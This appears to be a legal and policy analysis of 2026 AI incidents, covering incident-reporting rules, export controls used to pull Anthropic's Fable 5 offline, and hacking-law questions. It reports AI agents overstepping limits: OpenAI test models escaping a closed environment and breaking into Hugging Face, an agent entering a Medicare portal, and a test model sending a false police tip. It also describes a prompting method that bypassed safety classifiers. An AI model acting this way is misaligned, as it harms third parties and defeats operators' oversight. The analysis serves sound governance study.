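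*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the force and leads it with Andrew Ferguson, Scott Kupor and Emil Michael. The force adopted its charter on 15 October, which gives it until about 12 February 2027 to work out how the government should handle advanced AI. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the force also agreed to commission a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers, with cybersecurity and critical infrastructure as one of three subjects. The force did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting.

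The main practical change is in reporting. The leaders told AI companies that "delayed notification" would "not be tolerated". They put Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. No statute backs the demand, but companies that sell to the government and have seen it use export controls on a competitor will probably take it seriously.

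The day after the meeting, NIST, the NSA and CISA published voluntary practices for handling incidents that occur while a company trains and evaluates AI agents. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that a "control incident" happens when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures, even if no outsider is affected. Unlike an ordinary cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system is the target, a control incident originates in the AI system. The guidance excludes cases in which an outsider has manipulated the agent, for example by hiding instructions in a web page.

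Under the guidance, companies should also share near-misses, keep logs that nobody can alter undetected, and strengthen their controls before restarting a system. Its reporting trigger is better than California's for finding dangerous capabilities, because it would cover a model that escapes from its test environment even if nobody is harmed.

In an early example, Anthropic disclosed in October that a model in testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to a live State Department website during May and August. The model was supposed to fill in a practice form, which had failed to load. Anthropic itself reported this to the government. In another case, one of its models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic noticed in late September, and the police heard in early October. The police complained about the delay, most of which came before Anthropic knew about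 the tip.

A candid report can also hurt the company that writes it. Hoefer notes that an account of what failed and what engineers knew at the time would be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. Congress addressed this in CIRCIA by barring required reports as evidence in court. The Force cannot create that protection on its own, so companies may report promptly but say very little.

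The Force does not replace Directive 41. The FBI and CISA keep their roles, and Clayton's office already led intelligence support. But Michael's reporting system would send reports first to the Pentagon, which has no lead role under the directive when the victim is a private company. Unless the system forwards reports immediately, the agencies that investigate attacks and help victims could learn of an attack later than the Pentagon does. A developer in California might also have to file a separate report with the state, on a different form and by a different deadline.

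### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July, OpenAI tested the hacking skills of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model used only internally. It ran them in a closed test environment with some safeguards turned off. According to OpenAI's technical report, the models escaped that environment and broke into Hugging Face while trying to solve the test. The research model did most of this.

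Before the breach, OpenAI's agents had communicated with one another in unexpected ways in May and caused an outage in its internal systems in early July. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such warnings in the weeks before the breach. At that point OpenAI was the only organisation that could have known about the capability, and it apparently did not connect the warnings.

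Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to disclose the break-in publicly, in the middle of July. About a week later, on 21 July, OpenAI said that its own models had caused it, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026). OpenAI's investigation also found that the agents' activity had involved other third parties, which would have been hard for Hugging Face to discover on its own.

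The government's role is less clear. *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026) reports that the FBI declined to comment two days after OpenAI's statement. The FBI often doesn't comment on open investigations, so this is weak evidence either way about whether it was investigating. Officials did not publicly announce a coordination group. As far as is publicly known, the two companies did the urgent work, with Hugging Face defending its systems and OpenAI investigating its models. OpenAI published its full technical account on 26 August, five weeks after its first statement.

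The case is good evidence that the models could carry out an attack on a real company with no person directing it, which partly answers the objection that simulated networks are too easy. It is weaker evidence of danger from OpenAI's public products, because the test ran without the guardrails used on those products. OpenAI argues in its report that these guardrails would have flagged the activity as unsafe.

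The August testing framework focuses on models close to launch, so it would probably not have caught the problem, which came mainly from a research model with no announced release. A rule on reporting control incidents might have helped, because the events in May and early July may have qualified as incidents or near-misses. If officials had received those reports, they could have asked OpenAI to stop the tests before Hugging Face became involved, although they would have had no clear power to require it.

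### The Medicare breach

In the Australian case, nobody outside OpenAI knew about the breach for almost three months. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) draws on nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament in November. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), a blog post that relays reporting by the Guardian and others, adds the dates when the Australian Signals Directorate heard about the breach and when the agency first contacted OpenAI.

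| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | An internal OpenAI agent, asked to research medical spending, enters a Medicare statistics portal and retrieves public and non-public data |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach internally |
| 10 September, 2:42 am | OpenAI emails a Services Australia address meant for security tips from the public |
| 11 September, 2:12 pm | The agency's security team finds the email in a daily check |
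| 14 September | The team begins to confirm the weakness and to strengthen the system |
| 15 September | The team confirms it, and the agency tells the Australian Signals Directorate |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute know |
| 22 September | Services Australia first contacts OpenAI for details |

*OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that by 24 September the government had made the breach public and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese had criticised OpenAI's response.

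The longest delay was in detection. OpenAI found the breach about eight weeks after it happened, while reviewing billions of agent runs following the Hugging Face intrusion. Without that review, Australia might never have learned of the breach. OpenAI then took another four weeks to send the email. The company says it waited until it could describe the breach fully, but concedes that it should have shared its early findings. In September, the acting prime minister, Richard Marles, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Marles says Altman did not mention the breach.

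Under a 72-hour reporting rule like New York's, with a trigger wide enough to cover this breach, Canberra would have learned of it in mid-August, which would have cut almost four weeks from the 12-week delay. To cut the other eight, OpenAI would have had to monitor its agents while they ran. The October guidance from NIST, the NSA and CISA is partly aimed at this, with advice on logs and on reconstructing what agents did.

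The Australian side also lost time. OpenAI's email sat unread for about 36 hours, and the news took nine days to reach the officials responsible for national cyber policy. The agency took 12 days to contact OpenAI, even though the email had offered a briefing and supporting evidence. Meanwhile, some government staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready.

Still, the agency's own security staff acted first. They started checking and repairing the system before the Signals Directorate or any minister was involved, and needed no special powers to do so. OpenAI found no sign that its agent had read patients' records, taken credentials or kept a way back in, but nine days would have been far too long with a more harmful intrusion.

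Australia's critical-infrastructure law requires operators of that infrastructure to report the most serious cyber incidents within 12 hours and others within 72 hours. It puts no duty on a foreign AI company whose model carried out the break-in, which may be one reason the government now plans AI safety legislation for 2027.

### Whether an accidental intrusion is a crime

The main US hacking law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. One of its central offences is intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and obtaining information from it. Most of its offences involving damage also require intentional access. The law covers computers abroad if their use affects US commerce or communications, so it could apply to the Medicare portal despite the portal's location.

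Intent is the harder problem. In 1991, in *United States v. Morris*, a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of Robert Morris, a student whose self-spreading program had crashed thousands of machines. Morris hadn't meant to do damage, but the court held that this was no defence. The word "intentionally" in the statute applied only to the access, and he had meant his program to enter other people's computers.

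A prosecutor could cite *Morris* to show that a person can commit the offence through software, and that accidental damage does not excuse it. OpenAI could reply that the same case supports its defence, since it did not intend the access either. It had put its models in a closed environment to keep them away from other people's systems. *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, saw "no malicious intent" by OpenAI. The statute does not require malice, but it would be odd to find that OpenAI intended access it was trying to prevent.

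A prosecutor might instead point to the model's own behaviour, since it pursued the access step by step. But a model is not a legal person, so nobody can charge it. Courts attribute employees' intent to their company, but they have no settled rule for doing the same with an AI agent. Trying to establish one in a criminal case would be risky, because courts usually read unclear criminal laws in the defendant's favour.

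The remaining route is wilful blindness, which lets courts treat a defendant as knowing a fact that it believed was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming. From what is public, OpenAI's missed warnings look more like carelessness. The argument would be stronger against a company that repeated the same kind of test, with the same weak controls, after its models had broken into somebody's system.

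So the Act probably does not fit the Hugging Face or Medicare intrusions. It fits much better when a person tells a model to attack somebody, since the access is then intentional and the model is the tool. Executive Order 14409's instruction to prioritise prosecutions is about people who do this. Australian law has much the same problem, because its basic offence of unauthorised access to restricted data requires a person to intend the access and know it is unauthorised. Bot Mutiny cites a TechCrunch report from September that Australia would investigate whether the breach broke the law.

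Victims can sue under the US Act if they lose at least $5,000 in a year, but they too must prove a violation, including intent. An ordinary negligence claim looks more promising because it depends on whether the developer took reasonable care. The earlier warnings would be directly relevant, as would the October guidance, which courts could compare with a company's precautions. But a negligence case can take years, so it doesn't help in an emergency.

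The Act is still useful at the beginning. On the first day, a victim usually can't tell whether a criminal, a foreign government or a runaway test is behind the intrusion. The FBI can open an investigation because a crime may have taken place, and it can seek logs with a subpoena or a warrant before settling the question of intent. If the cause turns out to be an accident, the criminal case may end, but by then investigators will know which model was responsible and what it could do.

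After that, no US body is clearly responsible for finding out why an accidental intrusion happened. The Cyber Safety Review Board used to study major incidents without assigning criminal blame, but Homeland Security dismissed its members in January 2025, while they were investigating Chinese break-ins at American telephone companies. In November 2026, members of both parties proposed a new board for cyber and AI incidents (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*).

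## Export control law as a way to cut off a model

Neither the FBI nor CISA can order a developer to take a model offline. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department came close to doing so under export control law, when it sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could be given access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone. However, the law probably does not cover most of what Commerce used it for.

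### How a licence requirement works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the president regulate exports of goods, software and technology. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision by Congress's audit agency, explains that the president must use this power mainly through the Commerce Department. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the controls day to day under the Export Administration Regulations.

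The regulations apply only to items that are "subject to" them. According to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026), that covers almost everything located in the United States, everything of US origin wherever it is, and some foreign products made with American parts or technology. An item can be a physical good, software, or "technology", which is information necessary to develop, produce or use another item, such as a blueprint for a jet engine.

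There also has to be an export. The rules cover sending an item out of the United States, moving it from one foreign country to another, and passing it on within a foreign country. They also cover releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, which is called a deemed export. The law treats this as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, so showing a blueprint to a Brazilian engineer in Ohio counts as exporting it to Brazil. U.S. green-card holders are not foreign persons under these rules.

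Finally, a rule must require a licence for that particular export. Often the rule comes from the Commerce Control List, which gives sensitive items a classification number and sets out which destinations need a licence. Most American products are not on the list and can go to most countries without a licence. But BIS can also require a licence because of who will use an item or what they will use it for, and these end-use rules cover unlisted items. In June 2026 BIS was not enforcing any listed control on AI models, so it used an end-use rule.

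### Why an is-informed letter is fast

Adding an item to the control list requires a new regulation, which can take months. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) explains that an is-informed letter to a single company takes effect immediately, without the public notice and comment that a new rule normally requires.

The State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee in July that an is-informed letter needs no formal sign-off from them. He also said that the Anthropic letter had not gone through interagency review (S&P Global, 2026). Agencies must send new rules to Congress before the rules take effect, but GAO notes that this requirement does not cover rules addressed to a single identified entity, so it probably does not cover a letter to one developer.

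The June letter bound Anthropic until BIS changed or withdrew it in another letter, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic could apply for licences through BIS's ordinary online portal and faced civil and criminal penalties if it ignored the requirement.

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) reports that Commerce had fairly regularly sent these letters to American makers of chips and chip-making equipment, requiring licences for sales to particular customers in China that might be involved in weapons of mass destruction. The Anthropic letter covered every foreign person in the world, while the earlier letters usually concerned known buyers.

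A letter is fast, but it also binds only the company that receives it. A competitor can keep selling an equally capable model, which is somewhat unfair to the recipient and leaves some of the danger in place.

### The two grounds Commerce cited

The letter relied on one section of the Act and one section of the regulations, and each has a different weakness.

The first is 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), which covers "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security. It requires Commerce to control these technologies and allows interim controls. One example it gives of an interim control is informing a person that they need a licence, which fits the form of the June letter well. The provision sets no geographic limit. Commerce must at least require a licence for countries under a US embargo, and it can go further.

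The difficulty is that the section applies only after the government has identified a technology through an interagency process. That process must consider how far other countries have developed the technology and how controls would affect American research, and the public must have a chance to comment. Four House members, two from each party, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 18 June. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they asked whether Commerce had completed this process before treating the two models as an emerging technology and, if not, what allowed it to skip the process. Kessler's testimony suggests that there was no such process for these models.

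Commerce could reply that BIS asked for public comments in 2018 on a list of possible emerging technologies that included artificial intelligence. It could also argue that interim controls would be pointless if each new model needed a full consultation first. The second argument makes practical sense, but the statute ties interim controls to technologies already identified, and "artificial intelligence", as listed in 2018, is a very broad category.

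The second ground is section 744.22(b) of the regulations. It lets BIS require a licence for specific exports of any item subject to the regulations if there is an unacceptable risk that the item will reach a "military-intelligence end user", or serve a military-intelligence purpose, in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. BIS can do this without prior consultation. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported offensive skills provide a factual basis for the finding of risk.

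The rule covers military intelligence in named countries, so it is a poor basis for cutting off a hospital in Canada. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Commerce did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible, and the House members also asked for the factual basis of Commerce's finding.

The government's best answer is that the rule covers "diversion", in which an item reaches the wrong user by an indirect route. A Chinese intelligence officer could open an account through a front company in Singapore, and Anthropic could not reliably tell who its users were. A ban limited to users who admitted to being in China would achieve very little. This argument is serious for anonymous online accounts but much weaker for Anthropic's own foreign employees, whom the letter also covered, because Anthropic knows who they are. Commerce exempted those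 employees from the Mythos 5 restriction two weeks later.

Among their twelve questions, the House members also asked which technical evaluations Commerce had relied on, whether other public models had the same capability, what would persuade the department to lift the requirement, and who would decide. Another developer would need much the same information to avoid getting a similar letter. The members asked for answers by 26 June and offered to hear sensitive material in a classified meeting.

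### Weights and dangerous outputs

To require a licence, Commerce needs both a valid ground and an export. Whether there is an export depends on what Commerce is trying to control, which could be the model's weights, its dangerous output, its use from abroad, or its use by a foreign national inside the United States.

Three BIS advisory opinions on cloud computing come up repeatedly in this debate. Latham & Watkins summarise them, and the last column of the table shows how they apply to a model like Fable 5.

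| Year | What BIS concluded | How well it fits a hosted AI model |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | A company that rents out computing power is not the exporter when a customer exports the results | Partly: an AI developer supplies the model as well as the computers |
| 2011 | The cloud company therefore needs no deemed-export licence for foreign IT staff who can see customers' controlled data | Poorly: the model belongs to the developer, not to a customer |
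| 2014 | Letting people use software in the cloud is not an export of that software if they do not download it | Closely |

Export controls are easiest to defend when they cover the model's weights. Rozenshtein calls the weights "the actual technology item itself", and sending a copy to a server in another country would be an ordinary export. Letting a foreign employee work directly with the weights is probably a release, according to Harvard Law Review. The three opinions don't help the developer here, because they concern services in which the provider keeps its software or handles someone else's data. The exception for published material doesn't apply while the weights are secret.

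The definition of technology still leaves room for a challenge. It covers information necessary for some other item, and Mayer Brown points out that Commerce never said which item these models were necessary for. The definition does include the word "models", but that wording dates back to at least 1996 and had nothing to do with AI. Commerce could answer that the weights are information necessary to use a piece of software, because nobody can run the finished system without them, and that argument seems sufficient for weights.

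But a control on weights alone would have done almost nothing to restrict customers' access to Fable 5, because the weights never left Anthropic's servers. Rozenshtein notes that such a control would mainly affect foreign researchers at the company, possibly including people needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

Dangerous outputs are closer to what officials feared. If a model writes an exploit for a user abroad, the exploit might count as "technology" under the regulations, because it could be information necessary to develop or use something they control. According to Harvard Law Review, this theory helps the government because the user plainly receives the answer, so there is no dispute about whether the developer released it. Since 2022 the regulations have covered some technology for developing "intrusion software", with exemptions for reporting vulnerabilities and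 responding to incidents. Some of what a cyber-capable model writes would therefore need a licence, though much of what it writes for defenders would not.

A developer could cite the 2009 opinion to argue that the customer is the exporter of whatever the customer generates. This argument is not very convincing, since the model composes the answer. The exception for published material would protect an answer that repeats a public security advisory, but not a new exploit written for one person.

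The stronger objection is that the June letter did not mention outputs. It restricted two whole models, even for people who only wanted help with a contract or a spreadsheet. Harvard Law Review adds that answers the model has not yet generated are at most "potential access" to technology, and BIS has said that potential access is not a release.

The government can reply that it had no practical way to license outputs one at a time. If a safeguard bypass works, any user might obtain an exploit, and the only quick precaution is to cut off the model. Rozenshtein thinks whether this justifies a ban on all foreign access depends on how well Anthropic's filters worked, a factual question on which Anthropic and the government disagreed. With good evidence, the argument can support a short emergency restriction, but it weakens once the developer has fixed the bypass.

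### Use from abroad and inside the United States

In the simplest case, someone in Toronto types a question and reads the reply. Under the 2014 opinion, this looks like using software in the cloud, which is not an export. The user never sees the weights, the architecture or the source code. According to Mayer Brown, companies have relied widely on all three opinions, which were still on BIS's website at the end of June.

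The opinions carry less legal weight than regulations. Each answers a particular set of facts, and BIS never meant them to cover every kind of cloud service. The software BIS was considering in 2014 could not find zero-day flaws on request, so Commerce can argue that the opinions do not cover this new kind of product. Still, an agency that has given the same advice since 2009 would normally announce a change, and companies had no warning of this one.

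Commerce's best argument is probably about distillation, which means sending a model a huge number of questions and using the answers to train another model that picks up many of the same abilities. Anthropic itself has repeatedly accused foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek of doing this. If the answers can carry the capability abroad, keeping the weights in the United States may make little difference.

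Harvard Law Review compares models with ordinary programs to reject the argument that distillation counts as a release. A program exists as source code, which people can read, and object code, which machines run. An expert can sometimes recover the source code from the object code, but the regulations still exclude object code from the definition of a deemed export. If that laborious extraction does not count as a release, it is hard to see why distillation would.

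That comparison works better inside the United States than abroad, because sending object code to another country is an export. Another weakness of distillation as a reason for banning everyone is that it takes a great many queries. Preventing it could justify limits on bulk use or a ban on particular laboratories, neither of which would affect a person who asks ten questions a day. The copy is also an approximation, and the laboratory that makes it never receives the original weights.

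Anthropic could also have invoked the exception for published material in section 734.7. Harvard Law Review considers this a plausible defense because the exception covers widely disseminated software. The defense could apply only to Fable 5, the public product, and even there the government seems to have the better case. The exception requires that material be available to the public without restrictions on further distribution, and Fable 5's customers could use the model but could not copy it.

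A foreign national using the model inside the United States is the hardest case for Commerce. Nothing crosses a border, so Commerce would have to rely on the deemed-export rule, which requires a release of technology or source code. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that theoretical access is not one. A chat with a hosted model reveals less about how the model works than either of those would.

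Even if the chat were a release, it would count as an export to the user's home country. If a Canadian used Fable 5 in Boston, the export would be to Canada, which is not one of the countries in the military-intelligence rule. Commerce would have to rely on the risk of diversion, or argue that a foreign agent can distil a model as easily from Boston as from Beijing. That is true, but an American working for a foreign government could also distil the model, and the rule does not cover Americans.

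Export control law fits a model's weights well, some of its outputs fairly well, and its ordinary use badly. The June letter was mostly about use. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes the letter as stretching technology transfer laws to cover the mere use of a model.

### What export controls cannot reach

Export control law cannot stop US citizens or permanent residents in the United States from using an American model. They lost Fable 5 in June only because Anthropic could not separate them from other users. A developer that verified citizenship could have kept its domestic service running after receiving the same letter. This is a large gap for a cyber threat, because American criminals and foreigners with stolen American accounts could keep using the model.

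BIS also cannot recall published weights, and once anyone can freely download and share a model, the regulations no longer cover it because of the exception for published material. If BIS sent a letter to an American company shortly before a planned release, while the weights were still secret, the company would probably argue that the same exception makes publishing them lawful and that a ban would violate its right to free speech. No court has settled these questions for a model's weights.

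The government can refuse to lift a licence requirement until the developer has made the changes officials want. In practice, this gives the government a strong bargaining position, even though the requirement does not directly order the developer to repair anything.

### Rules that would fit models better

The Commerce Department issued a rule for this purpose, the AI Diffusion Rule, in January 2025, during the last days of the Biden administration. It added the weights of certain advanced closed-weight models to the export control list under the number 4E091, but did not cover weights that anyone could download. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told staff not to enforce it.

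GAO found in May 2026 that the rule was still legally in effect because Commerce had not finished the formal steps to remove it, though many accounts of the June letter treat it as already gone. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that BIS deleted the weights entry on 19 November. The government removed its only listed control on weights five months after using a less suitable power against two models.

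Mayer Brown suggests a holding category called 0Y521 as an alternative. BIS can use it to control an item that is not yet on the list while it works out a permanent classification. In January 2020, it used the category for software that trains neural networks to analyse satellite images. A 0Y521 entry could describe the capabilities that worry the government and apply to every developer whose model had them. The entry would be public, which answers the complaint about favouritism. But it would only settle which models need a licence, and Commerce would still have to show that letting someone use one remotely is an export.

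The Remote Access Security Act is meant to deal with that. It would let BIS license remote access, defined as a foreign person using a controlled item over a network from a location other than the item's. The Secretary would have to determine that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. As worded, the definition would cover the user in Toronto, and apparently also the Canadian in Boston if the server was elsewhere. No new requirement would apply until BIS wrote regulations.

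The House passed the bill on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. An earlier version passed the House in 2024 but stalled in the Senate. The new bill was in the Senate Banking Committee in March, and on 30 June Mayer Brown still described it as pending. It does not appear to have become law since.

Critics of the June letter argue that Congress would hardly need the bill if BIS already had the power it grants. One Senate sponsor, Dave McCormick, said that BIS has no authority to require a licence when foreigners use advanced chips remotely. Commerce can reply that an unpassed bill is weak evidence of what the existing Act means, and that the bill's sponsors were worried about Chinese companies renting chips. Both points are fair, but the gap in the law is the same for chips and models, and lawmakers still treated it as a gap after the June letter. Two of them introduced a separate bill about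 rented computing power on 26 June, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026).

BIS then restricted some remote computing without the new Act. Under the rule that took effect on 19 November, an exporter needs a licence to ship advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides large amounts of computing power to companies based in China or other arms-embargoed countries. The rule applies to the physical chip, which is clearly an export. BIS (2026) describes the rule as dealing with chips and servers, and it does not create a licence requirement for using an AI model. The law firm Wiley Rein concludes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that the rule narrows BIS's old position on hosted software without overturning it. Commerce did not use this public regulation to declare that using a hosted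 model is an export.

### Challenging a letter in court

The Export Control Reform Act exempts most decisions made under it from review under the Administrative Procedure Act, which usually lets companies sue to have a federal agency's arbitrary or poorly explained decisions set aside. A court will therefore not normally review whether Commerce weighed the evidence about Fable 5 sensibly.

A company can still argue that an order violates the Constitution or exceeds the powers Congress gave the agency. The Supreme Court said in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025) that the second kind of claim rarely succeeds, and that it requires the agency to have acted entirely outside its powers and against a specific prohibition in a statute. An order based on a plausible but mistaken reading of "export" might therefore survive. A challenge to the missing consultation on emerging technologies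 may be stronger, because the Act expressly requires that consultation.

Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech, which makes litigation technology and had built its platform on Fable 5, sued the government anyway in federal court in Washington on 23 June. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion claims a contractual right to use the model and argues that the order exceeds both the Export Control Reform Act and the main sanctions statute. Part of the complaint relies on the sanctions statute's protection for "informational materials", although Commerce had not cited that statute as a basis for the letter. Legion asked the judge to vacate the order and signalled that it would also seek an injunction, according to The Next Web (2026).

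Legion faces an extra difficulty because it is a customer. The government can argue that the letter never required Anthropic to cut off Americans, so Legion's American staff lost access because of how Anthropic chose to comply. Legion's employees in Canada help its case on this point, because the letter covered them directly.

The larger problem is that the order no longer exists. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement on 30 June, a week after Legion filed its complaint. Courts normally dismiss a case when there is nothing left to vacate, but they can make an exception if the government voluntarily ended the conduct and might repeat it. Legion could quote Kessler's July testimony that BIS has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if developers do not follow the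 voluntary process.

No ruling in the case appears to be public, and no court seems to have decided whether using a hosted model is an export. Commerce could still send another letter on the same theory, and the developer would have to comply or risk penalties while it tried to get a court to hear the question.

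## The June 2026 order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic is the only known government action that took a frontier model offline after the public had started using it. Fable 5 was unavailable worldwide for almost three weeks. Officials and Anthropic still disagree about how serious the danger was and whether the company refused to deal with it.

### The release and Amazon's warning

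On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to a small group of Project Glasswing partners. Both use the same underlying model, so only safeguards kept Fable 5's users from accessing the hacking skills that had worried governments since April. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the main safeguards as classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests or answers that look dangerous.

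US officials and AISI helped test the safeguards before the release, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* cites a person close to Anthropic who said the government had also approved the release. Any approval must have been informal, because the testing framework under Executive Order 14409 was almost two months from completion.

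The government and Anthropic already distrusted each other. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that officials had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and that Anthropic later told them it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. Anthropic cut the company off when the government asked. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that the White House says it first threatened export controls over that episode. The Post also reported that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

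Researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and hosts its models, found a way to prompt Fable 5 that bypassed its safeguards, and they told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding during a call with White House officials about something else, and they sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent about the bypass but said he was worried about every company's frontier models. At least five other companies also called officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

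Treasury Secretary Bessent was the first cabinet member to hear of the problem, although his department had no power over AI models. He had been leading the administration's response to Mythos because of the threat to banks, and people called him because they knew he was interested.

### The letter of 12 June

An administration official told Axios that officials spent hours early on Friday trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the new model. An Anthropic source described a call at 1 p.m. Eastern time in which the company was given 90 minutes to take both models down because of an unspecified "national security threat". By the source's account, that deadline had passed almost three hours before the Commerce letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., though later reports often say the letter set the 90-minute deadline.

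Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the order. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that he acted at President Trump's direction and phoned Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to tell him it was coming. His letter did not describe the bypass. It covered transfers "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026).

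Axios, citing a US official, reported that Amodei called Lutnick back that evening after realising that the letter effectively meant taking the models offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal. Users lost access at about 10 p.m. Lutnick's reported reply weakens the argument that Americans lost access only because of how Anthropic chose to comply.

Customers had no notice. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the United Kingdom had been using Fable 5 when it became unavailable. Six days later, members of Congress were still asking the Commerce Department why it had issued the order. There is no public sign that the US government warned allied governments, even though a British agency had helped test the model.

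### What the two sides say happened

Most of the government's account comes from unnamed officials and from David Sacks, a White House adviser who posted his version online the next day. Anthropic published statements, and people close to it spoke to reporters. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports several of the conflicting claims.

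| Disputed point | Administration officials and their allies | Anthropic and people close to it |
|---|---|---|
| What the bypass opened up | The full cyber abilities of the more advanced model | Routine defensive work that weaker models could also do |
| Whether Anthropic refused to act | Amodei called the risk minor and refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model | The company never refused a fix; officials gave no details and asked only for a shutdown |
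| Whether its leaders engaged | The company said Amodei was at a wellness retreat and out of reach | There was no retreat, and executives were in touch within 15 minutes |
| Whether Chinese access was a reason | Officials suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos | The White House never raised it in these talks |

On the first point, Anthropic has the better public evidence. After the shutdown, it tested whether other models could do what Fable 5 had done in Amazon's report. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and all eight models Anthropic tried could do the same, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. These are the company's own tests, but anyone with the report could repeat them because the other models are publicly available.

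The tests show that Amazon's examples were not especially dangerous, but they do not show whether the same method could have produced something worse. That would be the main question for an official worried about Mythos-level hacking. Anthropic says the method could not have done so, and that no one had found a universal jailbreak, one that would unlock a whole class of dangerous behaviour. The government has published no example of Fable 5 doing something that only a Mythos model can do.

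Anthropic's first statement, on 12 June, also left out the exploit code. It described a demonstration that found a few minor, already known flaws. Anthropic acknowledged the code on 30 June. Mythos Preview's clearest lead had been in writing exploits, so officials had some reason to take the code seriously before anyone had run the comparison.

Outside experts mostly sided with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and read the Amazon report at Anthropic's invitation, told Axios that the researchers had asked questions an ordinary defender would ask. More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter to Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross supporting Anthropic. Many of them had probably not seen the report, so I give more weight to Moussouris's reading than to the number of signatures.

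The two accounts of the refusal differ less than they seem to. In both, Amodei argued that the bypass was minor, and the models were still online when the deadline passed. It is unclear whether he also refused to fix the bypass. Anthropic could hardly have built and tested a fix in 90 minutes, so "fix or withdraw" in practice meant withdrawing the models. But the company could have paused Fable 5 for the weekend. It may also have known more about the bypass than officials told it on the phone, because Amazon had already told it about the problem.

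The claim about Chinese access has the weakest support. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, attributed it to one unnamed person and could not establish which group was involved or how the White House knew.

### How the models came back

Senior Anthropic engineers were in Washington by Sunday 14 June. eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington* (2026) reports that co-founder Tom Brown and policy chief Sarah Heck met at the Commerce Department on Monday with staff from CAISI and the National Cyber Director's office, and that Lutnick joined by phone from the G7 summit in France. By Tuesday the talks had ended without a deal.

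Anthropic argued that it had already dealt with the problem. CAISI and the NSA disagreed and asked for more changes, a US official told Axios. The White House science office and the Treasury's chief information officer also took part in the technical talks. Most of the consultation one might expect before such an order therefore happened after it. OpenAI, which was negotiating the release of GPT-5.6 at the time, was not privy to the discussions.

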